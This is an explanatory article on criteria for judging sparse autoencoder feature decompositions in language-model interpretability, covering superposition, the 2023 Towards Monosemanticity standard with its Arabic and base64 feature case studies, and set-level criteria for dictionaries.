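# Criteria for judging whether a learned feature decomposition is useful for interpretation

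## Splitting a layer's activations into features

A feature decomposition describes a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as a sum of simpler parts called features, in the hope that a person can understand each one on its own. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns features from the first network's activations. Researchers have trained SAEs on models of language, images and proteins. Training an SAE always produces a set of features, but the field has no agreed test for whether they are good.

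### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, the activation space, so one can speak of directions in it. The MLP layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, apply a simple nonlinear function to each number in a list separately, and researchers call each position in that list a neuron. They also study activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

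Interpreting activations one neuron at a time mostly fails in language models, though it sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a deliberately small language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active tells an observer very little about the text.

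The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, several others look faintly present too. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are rarely present together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals.

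Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five synthetic features, of unequal importance, through two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon. This clearly demonstrates superposition in toy networks, but for language models it remains a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful as an open question.

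Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Ordinary training therefore favours the neuron that fires in both contexts, even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues think this is why their attempts to train models with sparse, readable neurons failed, and they turned to decomposing activations after training instead.

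### The sparse autoencoder

The decomposition writes an activation $x$ as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which that feature is present in $x$. A feature thus consists of a direction and a rule for its strength, and the whole set of features for a layer is the dictionary. The rule comes from the half of the SAE known as the encoder:

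$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b) + b_e\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ acts as a detector for one feature, $b_e$ shifts its threshold, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A feature is therefore either absent or present with a positive strength. The other half, the decoder, adds up the directions to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

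$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty proportional to the total strength of the features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up to reduce that penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and varied the dictionary size from 512 features, equal to the number of neurons, to 131,072.

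When there are more directions than dimensions, many different sums reach the same point. Sparsity helps select among them, as well as keeping the result short. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue in a plane as three directions 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red and a salmon pink land on the same point. If a colour may contain at most two of the three, that point can only represent the dark red, but salmon and white can no longer be expressed.

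The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one token. The penalty in the loss controls L0 only indirectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so that L0 is $k$. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

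A transcoder is a network of the same kind as an SAE, trained to predict a layer's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used it as a sparse substitute for an MLP layer.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$, with $b=0$, and the activation is $x=(1.2,1.6)$. Feature 3 alone, at strength 2, reconstructs $x$ exactly, since $2\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$. At strength 1.8, the reconstruction is $(1.08,1.44)$, which differs from $x$ by $(0.12,0.16)$. The squared error is $0.0144+0.0256=0.04$, which is 1% of the activation's squared length of 4.

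An SAE may well assign a strength of 1.8 even though 2 gives an exact reconstruction. With $\lambda=0.4$, a strength of 2 has zero error and a penalty of 0.80, while a strength of 1.8 has an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. The penalty shrinks every strength somewhat below its most accurate value, which is one reason Gao and colleagues give for preferring TopK.

If each detector simply measured how far the activation extends along its own direction, the three strengths would be 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the three features would sum to $(2.4,3.2)$, twice the true activation. This is a small example of interference. TopK with $k=1$ removes it by keeping only the strength of 2. A ReLU encoder has no such selection step, so it has to learn detectors that differ from the directions they detect. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained SAEs, where the detectors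 of similar features tilt away from one another.

Feature 1 at strength 1.2 and feature 2 at strength 1.6 together also reconstruct the activation with zero squared error. Their penalty is 1.12, compared with 0.80 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature, but this arithmetic doesn't show how the network uses the activation. If direction 1 stood for French text and direction 2 for legal text, and later layers used the two separately, a French contract would contain two features. Direction 3 would then be shorthand for a frequent combination, even though using it would still give a lower loss.

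### Measuring and changing features

Explained variance extends the 1% calculation from a single activation to a whole dataset:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time. If the mean were the origin and every activation came back with a 1% error, explained variance would be 0.99. The measure concerns only the numbers in the activation; loss recovered, a related measure, concerns how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original.

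A dead feature never activates on any input. In practice, researchers count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate on any of a large number of tokens (Gao and colleagues use 10 million). A feature gets no training signal while it is inactive, so a dead feature tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary's features die without countermeasures. Using countermeasures, they limited this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4 activations.

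The share of dead features depends heavily on the model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead features on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% with the same set-up on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to coordinates that are large and nearly constant on every input. A detector that happens to point away from this constant offset starts training with a negative result on every input. ReLU sets these results to zero, and the feature stays dead. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand cut the share of features dead at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. A high count of dead features may therefore reflect a fault in preprocessing. Whatever the cause, it means that a dictionary can have far fewer working features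 than its stated size.

Ablation and steering test what a feature does. Ablation sets a feature, or a layer's whole output, to zero or to its mean. To ablate one feature, Bricken and colleagues subtract its contribution, replacing $x$ with $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$, and run the rest of the model as usual. In the example, ablating feature 3 leaves $(0,0)$ if its strength is 2, but $(0.12,0.16)$ if its strength is 1.8, because the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct remains. Steering raises or lowers a feature's value to change the model's output. For example, moving feature 3 from 2 to 5 shifts the activation from $(1.2,1.6)$ to $(3,4)$. A feature's downstream effect is the change that either intervention causes in later layers.

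### Why low training loss is not enough

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, or even whether it has a definite set of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore calls the directions in a dictionary only candidates and warns against treating them as the one correct basis. A low training loss shows that the dictionary reconstructs activations accurately and sparsely, but not that it has found the true features.

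Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that assumption on synthetic data, where the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and made some features far more frequent than others. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and L0. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the TopK version recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three types almost none, at an explained variance of about 0.67. These results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. The percentages do not transfer to language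 models, because real features are unlikely to be random directions that occur independently.

Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each and still have no structure worth studying. In the two-dimensional example, such a dictionary would contain a direction for every angle in the plane. Its error would be zero and its L0 would be 1, the best possible scores on both terms, but it would just be a list of the activations.

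Bricken and colleagues looked for a better single measure of a decomposition's quality. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead combined manual inspection with reconstruction error, counts of how often features fire, and toy models with known answers.

Researchers have proposed three broader, competing criteria for a useful decomposition. Bricken and colleagues require that a person can say when each feature is active and what it does, and that the features together explain much of the layer's function. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets conditions on the whole set of features, which should ideally match concepts one to one. Others judge a decomposition by how well it works on tasks, consistent with Gao and colleagues' remark that the end goal is features useful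 for applications.

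## The 2023 standard: interpretable activations, interpretable effects and share of function explained

Bricken and colleagues state their standard before they report any results. They begin with a dictionary that already rebuilds the activations of an MLP layer reasonably well from a few features at a time. Such a decomposition will be useful for interpreting the network, they write, if it meets three conditions:

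1. People can interpret when each feature is active. They have a description of the inputs that give it a large strength, and the description makes sense on diverse data, possibly including synthetic examples, or examples unlike the training text, designed to test it.
2. People can interpret each feature's downstream effects. This interpretation should be consistent with the description of when the feature is active.
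3. The features explain a significant portion of what the MLP layer does, as measured by the loss, which here means the language model's error in predicting the next token.

Bricken and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for a decomposition to be useful, but don't claim they are necessary. They set no thresholds, so readers must judge how well a description has to fit and how large a portion of the layer's function counts as significant. The conditions on activations and effects apply to each feature separately, while the condition on the layer's function applies to the dictionary as a whole. The conditions don't require the features to be the network's true ones, and they allow two features to cover the same concept.

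### Where the condition on activations comes from

The demand for diverse and synthetic data has a history in research on image models. Bricken and colleagues relate it to three properties: causality, generality and purity. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) defined these properties for single neurons in *Curve Detectors*. They studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons like these really detect anything, and Cammarata and colleagues thought part of the disagreement came from conflating several claims.

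They use "causality" to mean that the neuron responds to curves and not to something that often occurs with them. Many of the photographs that excited one neuron most were of clocks, so someone looking only at those could conclude that it detected clocks. Cammarata and colleagues traced the neuron's value on each photograph back to the previous layer and drew the shapes that had contributed to it. The drawings showed curves. They also generated images from scratch to excite the neurons as strongly as possible, and these always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety.

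Generality means that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve. Photographs don't come with labels for radius or orientation, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves in many combinations of the two. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii and were largely indifferent to colour and brightness. Some of the drawings activated them up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles to test whether the neurons responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated the neurons less than curves did, but the response grew as the corners became rounder.

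Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function. To test this, one of the researchers sorted over 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to each. The sample covered the neuron's whole range of responses, because a second function could easily go unnoticed among the weak ones. Photographs with clear curves clustered at the strong end, with imperfect curves below them. Strong responses are rare, so Cammarata and colleagues also weighted each level of response by both its size and its frequency. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some of the photographs labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves. Still, 55% alone would be weak evidence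 for purity. A sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), approaches the question differently. It works out the algorithm from the network's weights and presents artificial curve neurons, built by hand, which respond to synthetic curves in roughly the same way as the natural ones.

Testing a description on both synthetic and natural data can expose mistakes that one kind alone would miss. The drawn curves showed that a tiny change in orientation or curvature can greatly alter a neuron's response, which would have been hard to see from photographs alone. In the next layer, a neuron looked like a curve detector with extra responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

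All three properties concern what makes a neuron fire. Even "causality" here refers to the path from the image to the neuron, so a neuron could pass all three tests without the rest of the network using its output. The 2023 standard addresses this possibility by requiring interpretable effects as well.

### What would pass if a condition were missing

A decomposition can meet the condition on function and still be mostly uninterpretable. If each of the 512 neurons in the layer that Bricken and colleagues decomposed counts as a feature, the dictionary reproduces the layer exactly and the model loses no accuracy, but people can't interpret most of the neurons.

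Without the condition on activations, a dictionary could qualify on clear effects alone. In a one-layer model, an engineer could choose directions that each mainly raise the probability of one word, but this wouldn't show what in the input activates them. Testing the condition only on familiar data can also leave a feature's meaning ambiguous. If all the French in a dataset comes from contracts, "French" and "French contracts" can describe a feature equally well. Telling them apart requires other French text, such as a recipe, written or found for the purpose.

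Without the condition on effects, features could track patterns in the activations that the network never uses. A layer's activations reflect the text as well as what the network does with it, and a correlation in the text can survive several steps of processing. An SAE will learn that correlation if it helps reconstruction. The resulting description might be accurate but have no bearing on how the network reaches its output. The consistency requirement would rule out, for example, a feature that is active on Arabic text but raises the probability of English legal terms. Both facts are easy to state, but someone who knew only when the feature was active would expect the wrong effect.

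Finally, without the condition on the share of function explained, a dictionary could meet the standard with one good feature. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, so a dictionary containing only a flawless Arabic feature would satisfy the other two conditions and leave nearly all of the layer's function unexplained.

### Six things the standard is meant to make possible

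Bricken and colleagues list six uses for a decomposition that meets all three conditions. Among them, researchers could determine what a feature contributes to the layer's output, and to the next layer's activations, on a specific example. Because of the decomposition's form, this contribution is the feature's strength times its direction, multiplied by the layer's output weights. Researchers could also monitor the network for a feature, such as one relevant to safety, and change the network's behaviour in predictable ways by changing feature values.

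A decomposition could also be used to demonstrate that the network has learned a certain property of the data, or that it is using that property to produce its output on a specific example. A feature that reliably tracks Arabic script may be enough to show that the network has learned to recognise the script. Showing that this knowledge influenced a particular prediction requires removing the feature and seeing the prediction change. The last use on the list is to design inputs that activate a chosen feature and elicit certain outputs, which requires an accurate description of what activates the feature and how it affects the output.

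Most of these uses can succeed with a single well-understood feature, even if the dictionary explains little else. Concluding that a topic is absent is much harder, because a monitor may also find no active feature when the dictionary lacks one for that topic or when the feature misses some cases. Absence is the likely explanation only if the dictionary covers most of the layer's function and its features rarely miss the contexts they represent.

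### Why effects are a real check

An SAE is trained on a layer's activations alone, without using the downstream weights or the model's predictions. A feature's downstream effects can therefore serve much like held-out data. A researcher can describe the feature from the text that activates it, predict its effect on the output, and check whether the prediction holds.

Interpretable activations can't provide such a check by themselves, since a dictionary may only have captured regularities in the text. Bricken and colleagues conclude that if the features' effects are interpretable too, their interpretability must be a property of the model. As a control, they shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. A language model's guesses about the effects of those features were no better than chance.

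### The Arabic-script feature

The most detailed evidence concerns four features from a dictionary of 4,096. These respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked these features because they are easier to analyse than most. For example, a short program can recognise Arabic script but not text about fantasy games, which another feature in the dictionary responds to.

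They call such a program a proxy. The proxy for Arabic compares how likely a piece of text $s$ is in Arabic writing with how likely it is in general. By Bayes' rule, this equals a ratio that is easier to estimate:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The proxy sets $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character belongs to the Arabic script, and to $10^{-10}$ if any complete character does not. Since Arabic makes up 0.13% of text, a wholly Arabic string scores about 6.6 in natural logarithms, and a string with one non-Arabic character scores about −16.4. The proxy is therefore close to a yes-or-no test. It is crude because it counts a full stop inside an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

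Bricken and colleagues split the condition on activations into two measurable parts. Specificity means the context is usually present when the feature is active (statisticians would call this precision). Sensitivity means the feature is usually active when the context is present. They put specificity first because they consider it more important for ruling out polysemantic features.

Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, over 600 times its share of the training text. The proportion ranges from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but it means that three in four of the weakest activations are on other tokens. Bricken and colleagues give more weight to strong activations because a feature's influence on this model's output grows in proportion to its activation. They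 weighted activations by size, as Cammarata and colleagues did, and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

The feature does less well on sensitivity. In a random sample it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. The model often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature usually responds only to the second. Other features are active on the tokens it misses, so the dictionary as a whole represents Arabic script better than its main Arabic feature does. Bricken and colleagues measure sensitivity and specificity together by correlating the feature's strength with the proxy over 40 million tokens, and they report a correlation of 0.74. This leaves about 45% of the variance in the feature's strength unexplained, partly because the strength varies within Arabic text and a yes-or-no proxy can't capture that variation.

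### From activations to effects

A language model ends by giving each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converting all the scores into probabilities. A feature's logit weight for a token is the amount by which one unit of the feature's strength raises that token's logit, according to a linear approximation. Bricken and colleagues compute the weights for all tokens at once by following the feature's direction $d_i$ through the rest of the model:

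$$d_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $W_{\text{down}}$ contains the MLP layer's output weights, $\pi L$ approximates layer norm, a rescaling step, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the result into logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each feature's weights are shifted to make their median zero. As an invented example, if a token has a logit weight of 0.5 and the feature has a strength of 4, the token's logit rises by 2. This multiplies its odds against a token with zero weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

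For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights near zero, but a small separate group has much higher weights. This group appears to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that form the first halves of split Arabic characters. The feature both detects and predicts Arabic script.

Logit weights can overstate what a feature does. The weights may be too small to matter, the feature may be active only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of layer norm may be poor. Bricken and colleagues therefore ablated the Arabic feature throughout each passage and compared the model's predictions with and without it. In the passages they display, ablation made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens where the feature had been moderately or strongly active, and the effect was larger where the feature had been stronger. The only tokens the model predicted better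 without the feature were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

A third test pinned the feature at its highest observed value and gave the model a prompt with an obvious continuation, the numbers from 1 to 10 separated by commas. The model produced Arabic text. This confirms that the direction can cause the expected behaviour, although the network would never reach that value in the middle of a number sequence unaided. Ablation is better evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, because it removes activation that was already present.

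Bricken and colleagues also checked that the SAE feature wasn't just a copy of a single neuron. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When they searched for neurons with Arabic among the 20 texts that activate them most, they found only one, with one Arabic example, so anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

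They then trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point and trained a separate SAE on it. The activations of the closest feature in that SAE have a correlation of 0.91 with the original feature's across 40 million tokens. This suggests that the feature is more than an accident of one training run, although universality isn't one of the three conditions. The logit weights of the two features have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features have high weights for Arabic tokens, but the small weights for thousands of other tokens, which look like noise, dominate the calculation.

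An extreme case of the same mismatch involves a pair of features that respond to an abbreviation for a scientific journal. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly raise the probability of the full stop that follows the abbreviation, but their effects on other tokens mostly differ. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the tokens that actually came next in the text, features with similar activations across the two models also had similar effects. The apparent match between a feature's effects and its activations can thus depend heavily on whether the measure includes tokens that had no chance of occurring.

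### Base64 and the limits of a proxy

The four features differ far more in how well they match their proxies than in how well they match their counterparts in the second model:

| Context | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

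Bricken and colleagues attribute the fourth feature's 0.38 mostly to an overly broad proxy, rather than to "base64" being a poor description of the feature. The proxy models base64 as a random sequence of the 64 permitted characters. Hexadecimal strings, another common way of writing computer data, use 16 of those characters and look nothing like ordinary text, so the proxy counts them as base64 too. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature correctly does not activate on those strings.

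The base64 feature also covers less than its name suggests. A dictionary with 512 features has one feature for base64, which seems to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three. One activates mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer would usually have merged two digits in a row into one token, so a single digit is evidence that something else comes next. Bricken and colleagues could not explain the third feature until they decoded the strings that activated it and found that these contained readable text.

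This explanation is convincing, but they worked it out after seeing the low figure. A correlation of 0.38 could come from a bad feature, a loose description or a faulty proxy, and we can't tell which from the number alone. The proxy can be at fault even when the correlation is high, as with the DNA feature. In all but two of the displayed examples where that feature and its proxy disagreed, the feature was responding to real DNA in a format the proxy didn't recognise, such as sequences with spaces. Someone has to read the examples to settle such cases, which is feasible for four features but not for thousands.

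### Ratings of typical features

For the rest of the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues relied on ratings by a person and by a language model. They first set aside 168 dead features and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. Almost none of the extremely rare features in their dictionaries are interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that these features are artefacts of SAE training. The standard applies to each feature, so a strict reading would count these as failures.

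Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He divided each unit's activation range into equal intervals and judged them separately, so that a clear pattern among the strongest examples couldn't hide the lack of one among weaker examples. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The rubric gives up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fit it, 3 for how well the output tokens fit it and 3 for how specific it is, for a maximum of 14. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where a 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

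The gap in scores is too large for one person's taste to explain, but the absolute scores are less certain. Jermyn was the only annotator, and the group had developed the method he was judging. The interpretations also fitted stronger activation intervals better than weaker ones. If features, like the curve neurons, are weakly active most of the time, sampling equally across strengths gives them higher scores than sampling across tokens would. The score also combines the conditions on activations and effects, so a feature with a perfect activation pattern and meaningless effects could in principle earn 11 points. Bricken and colleagues regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

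An automated evaluation covered more features by using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons. Claude read 49 examples of a feature's behaviour and wrote a short description. In a new session, given only the description, it predicted how strongly the feature would activate on each token of 60 unseen examples. The automated interpretability score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations. Features scored significantly higher than neurons.

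The 60 examples were deliberately chosen to include many on which the feature was active. Bricken and colleagues also weighted the examples to match how often each feature is active in ordinary text, and many features then scored close to zero. Most features are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight falls on text where the feature is inactive, and even a few false alarms outweigh the correct hits. They consider this weighting too harsh on false alarms and too lenient on descriptions that predict almost nothing. The low scores still show that a description can separate strong examples from weak ones and yet be too loose to locate the feature in ordinary text.

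In the test of effects, Claude received the same description and a list of tokens, half with high logit weights for the feature and half random, and was asked which would plausibly come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. If Claude identified some answers and guessed the rest at random, it identified 48% for features and 16% for neurons.

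This result supports the condition on effects, but less directly than it may seem. When Claude wrote the descriptions, it saw both examples of active text and the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes. The test excluded the top ten of these tokens, but a description written with them in view already contains information about effects. Jermyn's rubric also told him to base his interpretation on both kinds of evidence. The ratings therefore show that one description can usually fit both a feature's activations and its effects. They don't measure how often someone who knew only when a feature was active could predict its effects, and effects are a good check because they test that kind of prediction. The Arabic case comes closer to such a test because its proxy uses nothing about the output.

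The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported an independent replication on a different one-layer model, in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. He could interpret a significant fraction of his SAE's features, but more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the detectors of these rare features all pointed in almost the same direction. He couldn't work out what the rare features had in common. The same direction appeared when he retrained the SAE from other starting points, which suggests that it reflects something in the model.

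### The share of the layer's function

Bricken and colleagues say the question they are least able to answer is how much of the whole layer the features explain. Their main evidence is loss recovered. Setting the MLP layer's output to zero increases the model's loss when predicting text. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increases it only 21% as much, so the features recover 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovers 94.5%.

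"Towards Monosemanticity" advises treating both percentages with considerable caution. They are measured against a model with the layer switched off, which is an especially poor baseline, so they are probably overestimates. Further progress also becomes harder, because the remaining loss depends on a long tail of rare features. In the paper's experiments, using 32 times as many features reduced the unexplained share from 21% to 5.5%.

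The 79% figure is also hard to combine with the ratings, because loss recovered counts the contribution of every feature, whether or not anyone can describe it. The share of the model's function that people understand must therefore be smaller. The 94.5% is even harder to interpret, since the median rating of 12 and the accuracy of 74% both come from a different dictionary, the one with 4,096 features. Bricken and colleagues suggest combining the conditions in one measure by replacing each feature's true strength with the strength predicted from its description and testing how well the model still works. They estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

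### A model with one layer

All of these results come from a very weak language model, which Bricken and colleagues chose partly because its effects are easy to read. Only layer norm and the conversion to logits stand between its MLP layer and its output, so the effects are nearly linear and the logit weights capture most of them. They point out that this also makes linear features more likely, and that the results may be less likely to hold for deeper models. As reassurance, they cite *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), parallel work that found features in a six-layer model to be substantially more interpretable than neurons. Eight months after the Bricken paper, many of the same Anthropic researchers extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly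 and colleagues, 2024). Whether the method could scale that far had been a major concern for them.

The condition on effects, in particular, is harder to test in deeper models. In the small model, every feature acts directly on the prediction of the next token, so the purpose of a feature for Arabic script can be seen in the Arabic characters it makes more likely. A feature in an early layer of a deep network may affect the output mainly by changing other features through many nonlinear steps, but its logit weights describe only its direct effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues discount the Arabic feature's weak responses to other text by assuming that stronger responses have larger effects, and they note that there is no watertight argument for this assumption in larger models.

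## The view that the feature set as a whole must match the model's concepts

Two of the three conditions in the 2023 standard apply to single features, so a dictionary can consist entirely of readable features and still describe the layer poorly. It may have no feature for some concepts the model uses, several features for the same concept, or features that divide a concept in an arbitrary place. The remaining condition, on the share of function explained, can reveal missing concepts, mainly common ones, but not the other two faults.

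These faults matter when someone uses the dictionary to explain the model's behaviour. Suppose colour influences a model's predictions in 300 texts, and the dictionary has three colour features, for clothing, paint and animals, each active in a different 100 of those texts. All three have accurate descriptions and the right effects. But if a researcher ranks features by the number of texts they influence, each colour feature will rank below a feature that matters in 200 texts, although colour matters in 300. If the researcher ablates one of the three, the predictions in the other 200 texts won't change, and colour will look unimportant. Studying any one of these features on its own would not reveal the problem.

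### Five criteria for the set

Zhang and Wang base a standard on this concern in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They start from attribution, which divides the credit for an output among parts of the network or its input. A numerically correct attribution can still tell a person little if the parts are badly chosen. In their example, if the token "Socrates" turns out to be important in the syllogism about his mortality, the model may be responding to the name itself, to the fact that it names a person, to its place as the subject of a premise, or just to the capital letter. Features could remove this ambiguity if they matched concepts one to one.

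Four criteria follow from that one-to-one match. Picture a grid with a row for every feature and a column for every concept, and a mark wherever a feature represents a concept. In a one-to-one match, every row and every column has exactly one mark, so there are four ways to fail:

| Criterion | The fault it rules out | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | A column with several marks: one concept, several features | Similarity between the features' directions |
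| Completeness | A column with no mark: a concept without a feature | Accuracy of the reconstruction |
| Monosemanticity | A row with several marks: one feature, several concepts | How well a description predicts the feature's activations |
| No dead units | A row with no mark: a feature that represents nothing | How often each feature is active |

Zhang and Wang derive the fifth criterion, few active units per input, from the limits of human readers rather than from the need to match the model's concepts. A dictionary could match the concepts perfectly and still have a thousand features active on one token, and nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms. They measure this criterion with L0.

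The size of the dictionary also matters. If it has fewer features than the layer has concepts, some concept has no matching feature or some feature matches several concepts. If it has more, some feature matches no concept or several features match the same one. Only a dictionary with exactly as many features as there are concepts can meet all four criteria, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has. Zhang and Wang accept that on a real language model they can only collect indirect evidence, which depends on how finely one divides the concepts.

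Unlike the 2023 standard, this one also requires that features not duplicate one another or go unused. Its five criteria don't cover downstream effects, and Zhang and Wang call them necessary but not sufficient for causal use of the features, which also depends on what later layers do with them. Their standard is therefore best read as an addition to the condition on effects, since a set of features could match human concepts perfectly without being the units the network computes with.

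### Duplicates among the dominant features

Most evaluations give every feature equal weight when averaging. Zhang and Wang object that a few features account for much of the activation. In the SAEs they examined, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation strength on an input. They define a feature's dominance as its share of that total, averaged over inputs, and compare the most dominant quarter of each dictionary with the rest.

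Some researchers look for duplicate features by comparing the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compare directions rather than detectors because training already discourages duplicate detectors. Two features with the same detector are active on the same inputs at the same strength, so a single feature pointing along the sum of their directions could replace both and lower the sparsity penalty. Features that share a direction but have different detectors can be active on different inputs, and the penalty then does not favor merging them.

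Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. If redundancy were unrelated to dominance, the most dominant quarter of active features would make up a quarter of the members of redundant pairs. Across more than 600 SAEs, their median share was 1.64 times that (95% interval 1.51 to 1.74), and their share was above a quarter in 71.5% of the SAEs. These features also did slightly worse on a test of whether their descriptions predict how strongly they activate.

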